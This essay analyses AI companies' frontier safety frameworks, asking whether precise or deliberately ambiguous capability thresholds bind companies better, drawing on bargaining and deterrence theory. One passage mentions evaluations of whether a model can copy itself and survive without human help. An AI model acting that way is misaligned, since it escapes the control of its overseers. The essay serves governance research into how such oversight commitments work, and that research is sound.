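# Precise and deliberately ambiguous thresholds in AI companies' safety commitments

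## What a safety threshold promises and where it can be vague

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from those models. These policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks. Most rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards or a halt will follow. The capabilities are ones that could contribute to mass harm, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, or taking over much of the research that produces better AI.

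Some of these promises specify the exact capability and consequence. Others leave one or both to the company's judgement, sometimes because nobody yet knows how to be exact and sometimes because the company wants to be free to decide later. Strategists have argued for decades over whether states should be precise or ambiguous when they threaten one another.

### The idea and its spread

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, developed the idea when it was still called ARC Evals. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state which capabilities its current protections could handle and under what conditions it would have to stop until the protections improved. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the proposal, wrote a detailed primer a year later for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

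Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still want to. A model that could stand in for a human expert would remove the shortage of expertise, so Karnofsky makes that ability the "tripwire", the condition that activates the commitment. If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract advice on making these weapons. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could use them to remove the model's refusals. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

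Much of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can sign the same clause. Someone who expects them soon can sign it expecting safeguards soon, while a sceptic can sign it expecting to pay for little more than some testing. Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises could not be expected, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

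Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, turned the idea into company rules. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but none yet useful enough to matter. A model would reach level 3 if it could "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on a listed set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Level 3 required stronger security and safeguards that expert attackers had tried and failed to defeat. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement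 to the British government, called this promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had done the same by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. By then, the law had also begun to rely on these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

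### Five elements of a commitment

A commitment of this kind has five parts: a trigger, a test of whether a model has met it, a response, a penalty for breach, and a procedure for amendment. METR's original list also had five headings, but it separated the protections a developer needs from the developer's readiness to pause, which both belong to the response, and combined breach and amendment under "accountability". Breach and amendment should be treated separately because a company can escape a promise by breaking it or by rewriting it, and the two leave very different evidence.

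Any of the five can be precise or vague. The table shows an invented clause on biological weapons written both ways. In the notes to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggested the figures for education, money and time in the clause's trigger, as well as its 10 percent chance. The other numbers are made up.

| Element | Precise version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | With the model's help, a person with a college degree, no specialist training, $50,000 and six months has more than a 10 percent chance of making and releasing a biological weapon able to kill 1,000 people. | The model significantly increases the risk from biological weapons. |
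| Test | Every three months, and before any release, an outside laboratory gives 40 such people the model and a harmless task of equal difficulty. If five or more finish, the trigger counts as met. | The company assesses its models regularly, by methods it considers suitable. |
| Response | Within 24 hours the company withdraws the model and stops training stronger ones, until outside experts have tried for 200 hours to extract the dangerous advice and failed. | The company applies appropriate safeguards and may consider a pause. |
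| Penalty for breach | The company announces the breach within a week and pays a year's revenue from the model into a fund it does not control. | The company's leadership is accountable for this policy. |
| Amendment | A change needs a board vote and published reasons, takes effect after 90 days, and never covers a model already under test. | The company updates this policy as its understanding grows. |

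Companies' first commitments were closer to the open trigger. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) collected phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" from the early frameworks and noted how much room they leave for interpretation. This did little harm at first, because a model that failed an easy biology quiz, for example, was below the threshold on almost any interpretation. Interpretation matters much more once models pass the easy quizzes, so Karnofsky proposed attaching to each trigger a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run. One example is testing whether a model can walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show that, so the developer should then act as though the danger were real.

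An exactly worded threshold can still be measured imprecisely, partly because forty volunteers is a small sample. If the model's true success rate were 15 percent, well over the line in the invented clause, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that fewer than five volunteers would finish the task and the company would wrongly clear the model. At a true rate of 5 percent, the test would raise a false alarm about once in twenty runs. Somebody must also judge whether the harmless task is as hard as the dangerous one. Even so, exact numbers let people agree beforehand on which result counts.

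Real policies mix precise and vague commitments, and a vague one can undo a precise one. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power behind a model, and also every three months. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a test was triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause and analyse whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it concluded that the test had been, and that the model was not close to being dangerous, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This provision is sensible for a young science, but it left the decision to resume training to the company's judgement, even though the trigger for testing was numerical.

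The penalty for a breach is the part most often missing from these commitments. Anthropic's eight procedural commitments in 2023 included a responsible officer who would report deficiencies to the board every quarter and a channel for anonymous complaints, but no penalty for a breach. California now imposes fines from outside. They most affect companies that made exact promises, since a company that promised only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise. Changes to Anthropic's policy required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The company also reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

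### Two reasons for open wording, two places to put it

Deliberate ambiguity means leaving the trigger or the response unclear on purpose, to keep discretion or to make others cautious. Vagueness is unclear wording of any origin, and much of it comes from ignorance. In 2023, Anthropic declined to define level 4 because it said it was too early to do so "with any confidence". Anthropic (2026) described the higher levels as "intentionally left" largely undefined. The omission was intentional, but it counts as vagueness from ignorance because its stated purpose was to wait for knowledge. Outsiders could check that explanation because Anthropic had set a deadline, promising to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. Without a deadline, a company may learn enough to write the rule but leave it undefined because it is comfortable keeping its discretion.

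Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, similarly distinguish deferred specification, where a company promises to develop safeguards later, from discretionary language such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company needs no new biological knowledge to choose between "will pause" and "may consider pausing", though it might still be unsure whether a pause would be the right remedy. The researchers allow that technical uncertainty may justify both practices. A single sentence can also combine a wish for discretion with scientific uncertainty. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, defends qualitative thresholds as offering "important flexibility" at a time of "nascent and evolving understanding". An outsider cannot tell from the words alone which reason led a company to choose them, and so has to watch whether the wording changes as knowledge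 improves.

It also matters whether the trigger or the response is unclear. If the trigger is ambiguous, the company can accept that a dangerous model would require a halt but deny that this model is dangerous. Anthropic's "substantially increase" was an ambiguous trigger with a fairly definite response. If the response is ambiguous, everyone can agree that the model has reached the threshold and still not know what the company must do. Google DeepMind's first framework was closer to this type, because it listed critical capability levels but, as Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, left the company to decide case by case which safeguards went with which level. Staff and outsiders who want to hold a company to its word therefore need a better test when the trigger is vague and a firmer promise when the response is.

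### Threatening an opponent and binding oneself

A state draws a red line when it tells an opponent that crossing a declared limit will bring a serious response. The opponent chooses whether to cross, and the state judges whether a crossing has occurred and decides whether to respond. An unclear threat can be useful because these roles belong to different parties. An opponent who doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it.

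An AI company fills nearly all the roles in applying its own safety threshold. It trains the model that approaches the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and pays for the response. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the laboratories define the risks, select the criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the group has little power to enforce them. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, may reject its advice and may decide without it, though a board committee oversees those decisions. Any doubt about where the threshold lies therefore goes first to the people with the most to gain from a generous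 reading. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a related argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

Companies sometimes resolve doubt about a threshold against their own interest. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers who in 2025 could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic was one of them, but by its own account the burden on the company was reasonable. This leaves open what companies do when the burden is high.

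Nor is a company's promise addressed to nobody but itself. Anthropic has described whom it hoped to move:

- Staff came first. The policy was to be an "internal forcing function", so that teams treated safeguards as conditions of a launch.
- Rivals were to join a "race to the top" by adopting similar rules, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months.
- Governments were to take the crossing of a threshold as evidence that they should act.

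Customers were also an audience, and in its 2023 launch post Anthropic assured them that the policy would not disrupt its products. The promise can influence these four audiences only if they understand what it commits the company to. METR wanted a policy to be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave, and a promise to take appropriate measures hardly seems to be one. For would-be misusers, however, Anthropic's policy contained a threat: it provided for automated detection of attempts at catastrophic misuse and, in the worst cases, for work with the police or national security authorities. Uncertainty about what the company can detect may well make them more careful.

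### What it means to withstand pressure

Pressure is anything that makes a commitment hard to keep when it falls due, and it can come from rivals, investors, governments, staff or the need for revenue. A commitment withstands pressure if the company still shows the promised restraint under that pressure, and does so in the right cases.

A company that adds a cheap filter to a model it was going to delay anyway has kept its safety commitment, but it hasn't shown that it would keep it when that required a greater sacrifice. Preparation matters because it reduces that sacrifice in advance. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

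The condition about cases is needed because strictness alone doesn't make a rule good. A rule that halts harmless models and lets a dangerous one through has failed, even if the company obeys it faithfully. METR worried from the start about tests that "constantly sound false alarms", and a company that has stopped twice for no reason will find it harder to stop a third time. The two conditions can conflict. A company may hold to an exact threshold that is in the wrong place because too little was known when it was set. An open threshold lets the company respond to new evidence, but it can just as easily respond to financial incentives.

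Safety commitments need a separate rule for amendments, because a company can otherwise avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. The commitment has worked as intended if the company moves a threshold because new evidence shows that the old one misjudged the danger. But if the company moves it because compliance has become expensive, the commitment has failed, even though the company never broke a rule in force. A single announcement can give both kinds of reason, as Anthropic's did in February 2026 when it withdrew its unilateral promise to pause.

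## How an explicit line binds the company that draws it

A company that writes its own safety policy can ignore it or rewrite it. The policy restrains the company only if both carry a penalty, and exact wording helps only if it increases that penalty. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mainly for unions, governments and armies. Their work contains the best argument for drawing an explicit line, but also good reasons to doubt that the penalty for breaking a promise is as large as the argument requires.

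### Giving up options on purpose

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves nothing if the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has strengthened his position by giving up the option to pay more without a penalty, a move Schelling called a commitment.

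The buyer's bet fails as a commitment if the seller can't see it or if somebody can cancel it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has reason to accept, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, because the seller would have to find and pay them all. An AI company's commitment would have the same weakness if a single friendly committee could waive the penalty for breaching it.

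People who can't make such a bet can pledge their reputation instead. Union leaders who have persuaded their members that management can afford $2 an hour will struggle to settle for $1.60. Such a pledge works only if the public learns both the promise and the outcome. An AI company that publishes its thresholds but not its test results meets half of that condition.

Schelling also described, under the heading "casuistry", how a negotiator can weaken an opponent's commitment by showing that one of its terms, such as "productivity", is ambiguous. The opponent's supporters then can't tell whether he has kept it. An AI company that has promised to act when a model "significantly increases" a risk can weaken its own commitment in the same way, by supplying a second meaning of "significantly".

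Schelling was wary of commitments that rest on a bare figure. A union can hardly take a stand on $2.07½ an hour, because nobody could explain why a few cents less would be a betrayal, but it can take a stand on a principle, such as matching the cost of living, that happens to work out at $2.07½. A safety threshold set at a 10 percent chance of building a weapon is open to the same objection, since it could as easily have been 12 percent. The company can defend its figure more easily if it has published the reasoning behind it, such as an estimate of how many people would try to build the weapon and how many would die.

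A commitment can also protect the person who makes it. Yale, where Schelling taught, did not let instructors change recorded grades, so a student had nothing to gain by threatening them. A similar rule might help a chief executive resist pressure from an impatient investor.

### Why a well-meaning company would want to be bound

Schelling's buyer wants to beat the seller, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a policymaker with no opponent and the best intentions may need to be bound. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the Nobel Prize committee (2004) called it the paper's key insight when it honoured the two economists.

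One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once people have, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, even at great expense. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If the government could not build dams, people would stay off the flood plain and it would have nothing to spend. The trouble comes from choosing the best action at each moment, because people foresee the choice and act on it beforehand.

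Kydland and Prescott's main case was inflation, which they described with a short equation:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, u* is the unemployment rate when people predict inflation correctly, and λ is a positive constant. If people expect no inflation, the government can lower unemployment by letting prices rise. People anticipate this and come to expect inflation. Keeping prices stable would then push unemployment above u*, so the government lets inflation reach the expected level. Unemployment returns to u*, but prices are now rising. If the government had no discretion over inflation, prices would have been stable and unemployment would have been the same.

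A problem like the one on the flood plain can arise inside an AI company. Suppose its leaders promise not to release a dangerous model without strong security. If the product teams expect a waiver, they will put their engineers on features and promise customers a launch date. When a test then shows that the model is dangerous, the security isn't ready. Because a delay would now be very expensive, the leaders grant the waiver. If the teams had been sure the leaders would refuse, they would have built the security in time, and the company might have lost nothing. Anthropic's hope that its policy would be an "internal forcing function" depended on the teams believing that the leaders would refuse a waiver.

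Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker deviated from them. They also wanted rules to be slow to change except in emergencies, and suggested that Congress might legislate them with a two-year delay before they took effect. Two years would span several generations of AI models, so a company would need a much shorter delay. The purpose would still be to prevent anyone from escaping a rule in a current decision by changing it, since the change would take effect only afterward.

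Their argument supports having a rule more strongly than it supports any particular rule. They wanted economists to compare rules using a tested theory of how the economy behaves, but AI developers have no tested theory of which capabilities lead to catastrophe.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of international crises on the pledge of reputation. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a public confrontation between two states in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, the penalty for making a public commitment and then retreating from it. Because this cost grows as the confrontation goes on, a leader who intends to give way does best to do so early. Holding out therefore gives the opponent some evidence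 that the leader doesn't intend to give way.

An AI company can raise its own audience cost in much the same way. If it cites its safety policy at every launch and in every submission to a government, more people will have relied on the promise by the time the company has to keep it.

Three years later, Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by making a statement that will do them serious damage if they fail to act on it. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing if the opponent gives way. But tying hands also raises the risk of war, since two leaders who have both done so may be unable to retreat.

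An exact public threshold ties a company's hands, while spending $100 million on guarding a model's weights before any rule requires it is a sunk cost. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev has argued that military moves usually tie hands and sink costs together, because mobilised troops cost money and also change what a leader will want to do later. Similarly, a company can't recover what it spends on security, but the spending shortens any future pause because part of the work is already done. Outsiders can also check the spending years before they can check whether the company holds back.

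### Pause, breach or rewrite

A small model shows when exact wording changes what a company does. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a company's new model has reached a trigger and the promised safeguards aren't ready. The company has three courses open to it and takes the cheapest:

- It can pause, at a cost C in lost revenue and lost ground, less whatever it expects to save by avoiding an accident.
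- It can breach the policy by carrying on regardless. If outsiders agree that a breach has occurred, it pays a penalty A. The chance that they agree is q, so the expected cost is qA.
- It can rewrite the policy so that carrying on is allowed, at a cost R in delay, internal argument and public suspicion.

Let q be 0.9 for a precise line, because most outsiders who see the evidence will agree on whether the company crossed it, and 0.3 for an ambiguous line, because the company can always dispute whether it did. The penalty A is $1,000 million in every case, and the table is in millions of dollars.

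| C | R | qA, precise line | qA, open line | Company with the precise line | Company with the open line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | prohibitive | 900 | 300 | pauses | breaches |
| 2,000 | prohibitive | 900 | 300 | breaches | breaches |
| 400 | 200 | 900 | 300 | rewrites | rewrites |

The company pauses only if C is smaller than both qA and R. If it cannot rewrite the promise, it keeps a precise one when the pause costs less than $900 million and a vague one when the pause costs less than $300 million. The wording therefore changes the outcome only when the cost is between those two figures. Above $900 million, the company openly breaks even the precise promise. For it to keep that promise when a pause costs $2 billion, the penalty would have to be more than $2.2 billion.

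A precise line loses its advantage if the company can rewrite it cheaply. With R at 200, the company with the precise line changes the document, because that costs less than either a pause or a breach. If R were 500, the line would hold for pauses costing up to 500, and more precision would add nothing. A company that wants its promise to hold when a pause is expensive has to make the document hard to amend as well as clear.

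In the model, q depends on wording, but secrecy lowers it too. Suppose outsiders who see the test results will agree nine times out of ten, but they have only a one-in-three chance of seeing them. Then q is 0.3, and the precise policy is no better than the vague one.

The table holds R fixed, but precision probably affects it too, which is a point in favour of exact wording. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy and see that a 10 percent threshold has become 20 percent. A company that promised "appropriate safeguards" seldom needs to rewrite its policy, because it can change its mind about what is appropriate.

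A large penalty can also do harm. If the trigger fires for a harmless model, the same penalty that made the promise credible pushes the company into a pointless pause, a problem strategists call a commitment trap. The company needs no outside penalty if it expects a disaster, because C, its net cost of pausing, then shrinks or turns negative. But a company would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, for example, so pausing will look too expensive to it.

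### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

Everything in the model depends on A, and most of the evidence about such penalties comes from surveys about war. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) embedded experiments in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about an international crisis in which Tomz varied what the leader said and did. They thought worse of a leader who made a threat and then backed down. This held across a wide range of conditions, and the penalty grew as the crisis escalated. When asked why, respondents tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

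Because readers were randomly assigned to different versions of the story, the experiment gives good evidence that the story changed their opinions, but it is harder to say what in the story changed them. The standard design compares a leader who threatens force and then retreats with one who stays out from the start, so the two leaders differ both in consistency and in whether they made a threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, therefore separated an inconsistency cost, for saying one thing and doing another, from a belligerence cost, for threatening force at all. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on who supports the leader.

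An AI company's promise to pause threatens nobody, so only the inconsistency cost is relevant, and that is the part that shrank under closer study. Other research has reduced the estimate further. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) attributed much of the measured penalty to a belief that the leader was incompetent. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment in which Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. Those Americans can't have been worried about their own country's reputation.

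Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that the public punishes leaders both for threatening to fight and then staying out and for promising to stay out and then fighting. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021 and again found a penalty for the empty threat. But respondents were no less supportive of a leader who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had behaved consistently. A promise to pause is a promise of restraint, so an AI company that breaks it resembles the leader who escaped punishment. Two conflicting experiments on war can't settle what people would think of an AI company, but they show that evidence about empty threats may not apply to broken promises of restraint.

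Surveys also set q close to 1, because the researcher tells every respondent about the threat and the retreat, a page apart. Researchers then test whether A is above zero. Real voters must notice the threat, remember it and recognise that it was broken, while the leader's staff deny that it was. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) makes this objection to Tomz's study, arguing that the format makes a broken threat more prominent than ordinary news coverage would.

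Even a real penalty for backing down may be too small to make a threat credible. Tomz had not compared the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war, so Trager and Vavreck (2011) ran two large survey experiments to compare them in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. If a leader would lose more support by going to war than by retreating, an opponent has much less reason to believe the threat. This is the same comparison as the one between C and qA, measured in votes instead of dollars.

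### What leaders did in real crises

Historical cases avoid the artificial setting of a survey, and they offer less support for audience costs. Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states. They found no clear case in which a public opposed force before the threat and then punished the leader for failing to carry it out. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the plainest ultimatum in their set, yet they classed it as a case in which a democratic leader backed down without being punished for the empty threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the threat was made, so voters may have objected to the policy of backing down rather than to the broken threat.

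This finding matters for AI because much of a company's public may never have wanted a pause. If voters don't punish a leader for failing to start a war they oppose, customers who want a new model may not punish a company for releasing it after promising to pause.

Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make threats that could trap them. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders spoke of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and method open. When they did issue a clear ultimatum, it was almost always because they were already resolved to fight.

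A company may make a precise safety commitment because it already intends to keep it or expects it to be easy to keep. Companies with precise policies might then have better records than companies with vague ones even if the wording itself restrained none of them. To tell whether the wording restrains companies, one would need a case in which a precise commitment became much harder to keep than the company had expected.

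Snyder and Borghard list several of the many excuses available to leaders who retreat from a threat. They can say that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that a minor gesture, such as boycotting the Olympics, carried it out. The most useful excuse is new information. In survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard report, audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can point to new facts that make retreat sensible. Sometimes the excuse is true, as when the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all.

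AI science changes every few months, so an AI company almost always has new information. It can present most retreats as responses to what it has learned, and some will be. This keeps R low. An audience that wants to punish only the bad retreats has to judge the evidence itself, which few customers or voters can do.

Supporters of the theory reply that leaders who fear a penalty will avoid situations in which they might incur it, so historians will see the strongest penalties least often. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that historians can then examine the consequences. Both points seem right. Rare punishment doesn't prove that the fear of it is weak, but a theory that predicts almost no visible cases is hard to confirm.

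In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a conclusion similar to Snyder and Borghard's. According to *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, he studied crises between great powers that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He reasoned that audience costs could matter only if the opposing government understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down. According to Slantchev's reply, Trachtenberg found that opponents ignored such commitments even when leaders made them, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Slantchev objected that part of the criticism was misdirected, because the theory makes no claim about which types of government can generate audience costs.

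Statistical work offers some support for the theory. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to account for leaders planning around the penalty. They modeled repeated disputes in which each country has its own audience cost, then estimated those costs for 125 countries by finding the values that best matched the historical record. In their results, a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders were important determinants of the costs. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but the result makes sense because a penalty requires somebody who can find out about the retreat and somebody who can act on it.

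### Who could make an AI company pay

None of these studies observed a company. Whether their results apply to AI developers depends on who would find out about a breach, who would care, and what those people could do about it.

Chaudoin (2012), writing about international agreements, distinguishes people's dislike of inconsistency when a government breaks its word from their preference between the new policy and the promised one. An AI company's customers may dislike a broken promise but prefer the new policy, because it gets them a better model sooner. They are likely to leave only if they think the model endangers them, or that a company that breaks its safety promises will also break its promises about their data. Leaving is also harder than expressing disapproval in a survey. If the only comparable product comes from a rival with a weaker safety policy, a customer who switches rewards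 the company that promised less.

Investors gain even more directly from a breach, since a pause costs them money. They might still object if they feared a scandal or a lawsuit. Rival companies could respond by dropping their own restraints, which would hurt the company that first broke its promise, though some rivals would welcome the excuse.

Governments can fine a company, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with a pause costing $400 million. They can also pass stricter laws after a public breach, which a company might fear more than any fine. Those laws would probably apply to the whole industry, though, so the company that broke its promise would bear only part of the burden.

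A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is the closest equivalent of the rules for removing a leader that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found important. It lets directors punish the person who decides on a breach, even when the company as a whole would profit from it. This works only if the directors learn the test results from someone other than that executive and care more about the policy than about the launch.

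Staff have the best chance of noticing a breach, because some of them run the tests. Many may also have joined because of the promise, so they would object both to the inconsistency and to the policy itself. They can resign, refuse to work on the model or tell the public, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. But employees who own shares in the company lose money from a pause, and those who care most about the promise may leave early and lose their influence over the company. Suppose a wave of resignations would delay the company's next model by exactly as long as the promised pause, and at the same cost. With q at 0.9, the expected penalty is still a tenth less than the cost of pausing, so the company goes ahead. To change its decision, the staff would have to be able to cause a delay longer than the pause they are asking for.

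## How deliberate ambiguity deters and what it costs

Governments that threaten one another often refuse to say what would trigger a response, or what that response would be. The arguments for this ambiguity have shaped American policy on Taiwan for decades, but they concern threats against an opponent, whereas a company's safety policy mostly binds the company itself.

### A danger nobody fully controls

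Soviet leaders had reason to doubt an American president who threatened all-out nuclear war over a small Soviet advance, because such a war would destroy the United States as well. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a threat they could believe, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. The president need only enter a confrontation that might turn into all-out war against everybody's wishes, for example through a false alarm or an officer's panic, so he does not have to claim that he would choose such a war.

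Schelling illustrated it with two people in a boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip, the other has a reason to row. Schelling saw the American forces in Europe similarly, as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism. The daily risk of general war would rise as an invader moved from one wire to the next.

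A threat of this kind does less damage when it fails. If the United States threatens certain war and the Soviet Union advances anyway, the United States must either fight or lose its credibility. If it has instead created a one-in-twenty risk of war, it has a 95 percent chance of avoiding war. A successful advance also doesn't discredit the threat, because the aggressor has learned little about how dangerous the next advance would be, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe.

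The danger has to be real, though, and at least partly outside the threatener's control. Schelling pointed out that a government can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves both sides less sure of keeping the conflict limited. In much of what governments call ambiguity, the leader instead keeps control of the decision but hides what it is. Schelling distrusted this kind of ambiguity, and Benson's *Constructing International Security* quotes his complaint that loopholes weaken a threat if the other side can see them. Schelling's example was an unclear American promise about Quemoy, a Chinese Nationalist-held island just off the mainland.

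### Why a defender might hide the line

An opponent that knows exactly where the line is also knows what it can get away with. In a speech in January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in Asia that left out Korea. In The Hill's *Guidelines for laying down red lines*, the political scientist Seyom Brown blames the speech for prompting Stalin to encourage the invasion of the South. A known line also invites salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke the promised response. UC San Diego's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe how these tactics can wear away a trip wire. If the opponent has to guess where the line is, even a small step carries some risk.

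Ambiguity can also restrain an ally. Protection from the consequences of a risk can lead someone to take more of it, which economists call moral hazard, and Benson's book studies this problem in alliances. In 1954, the Eisenhower administration wanted to protect the Nationalists on Taiwan, but it feared that their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, would use a firm guarantee to drag it into a war with Communist China. Their treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. It covered other territories only if both governments later agreed to include them, so neither Mao nor Chiang could be sure whether the United States would defend Quemoy.

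An exact promise might have had the same effect if it had been conditional, such as a promise to help only if the other side started the fighting. Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to an ally. Of these, 139 had a condition of that sort, 74 promised help whatever happened, and only 46 were ambiguous. Benson argues, in part, that a condition works only if outsiders can tell whether it has been met. Skirmishes around the offshore islands were so frequent and hard to monitor that the United States would have struggled to establish who had started a war there.

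Ambiguity also preserves the defender's freedom of action. Chang-Liao and Fang (2022) describe American ambiguity over Taiwan as a way to give the island security without the risk of being trapped in an unwanted war.

Benson's model of ambiguity is closer to Schelling's chance mechanism than to a hidden decision. The defender publicly promises to intervene with some probability, such as 25 percent, and leaves the outcome to something outside its control. In practice, alliances often hand the decision to an outside body. Benson contrasts this kind of ambiguity with giving each side a different message, which Eisenhower also tried. In secret notes, his government told the Nationalists it would use its own discretion, while he and his secretary of state boasted in front of the Communists about using nuclear weapons. Benson doubts such a strategy can last, because both sides can see that the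 defender has a motive to mislead them.

### When an uncertain line works better than a known one

Whether a threshold deters depends on the size of the penalty for crossing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A challenger can advance any distance x from 0 to 10 and gains x by doing so. If it crosses the defender's line, it keeps its gain but incurs a penalty L. Suppose everybody knows the line is at 5. The challenger gets almost 5 by stopping just below the line and 10 − L by going all the way, so it stops below the line whenever L is more than 5.

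Now suppose that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the challenger has to choose its advance in a single move. An advance to x crosses the line with probability x/10, so the expected payoff is:

x − Lx/10

If L is 20, the expected payoff is −x. Any advance loses on average, so the challenger stays at 0. If L is 8, the expected payoff is 0.2x, which grows with x, so the challenger goes to 10.

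| Penalty L | Line known to be at 5 | Line equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | goes to 10 | goes to 10 |
| 8 | stops just below 5 | goes to 10 |
| 20 | stops just below 5 | stays at 0 |

Ambiguity works better than a known line when the penalty is above 10 and worse when it is between 5 and 10. In that lower range, the defender suffers the full advance and must also carry out a punishment that would have been unnecessary if the line had been known.

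With the penalty L at 20, an exact line at 0 would have stopped the challenger equally well. But few people would believe a defender who threatened such a penalty over a trivial step. When the line is uncertain, an advance of 0.1 carries only a 1 percent chance of the penalty, a threat that is easier to believe. Schelling's one-in-twenty risk of war has the same advantage.

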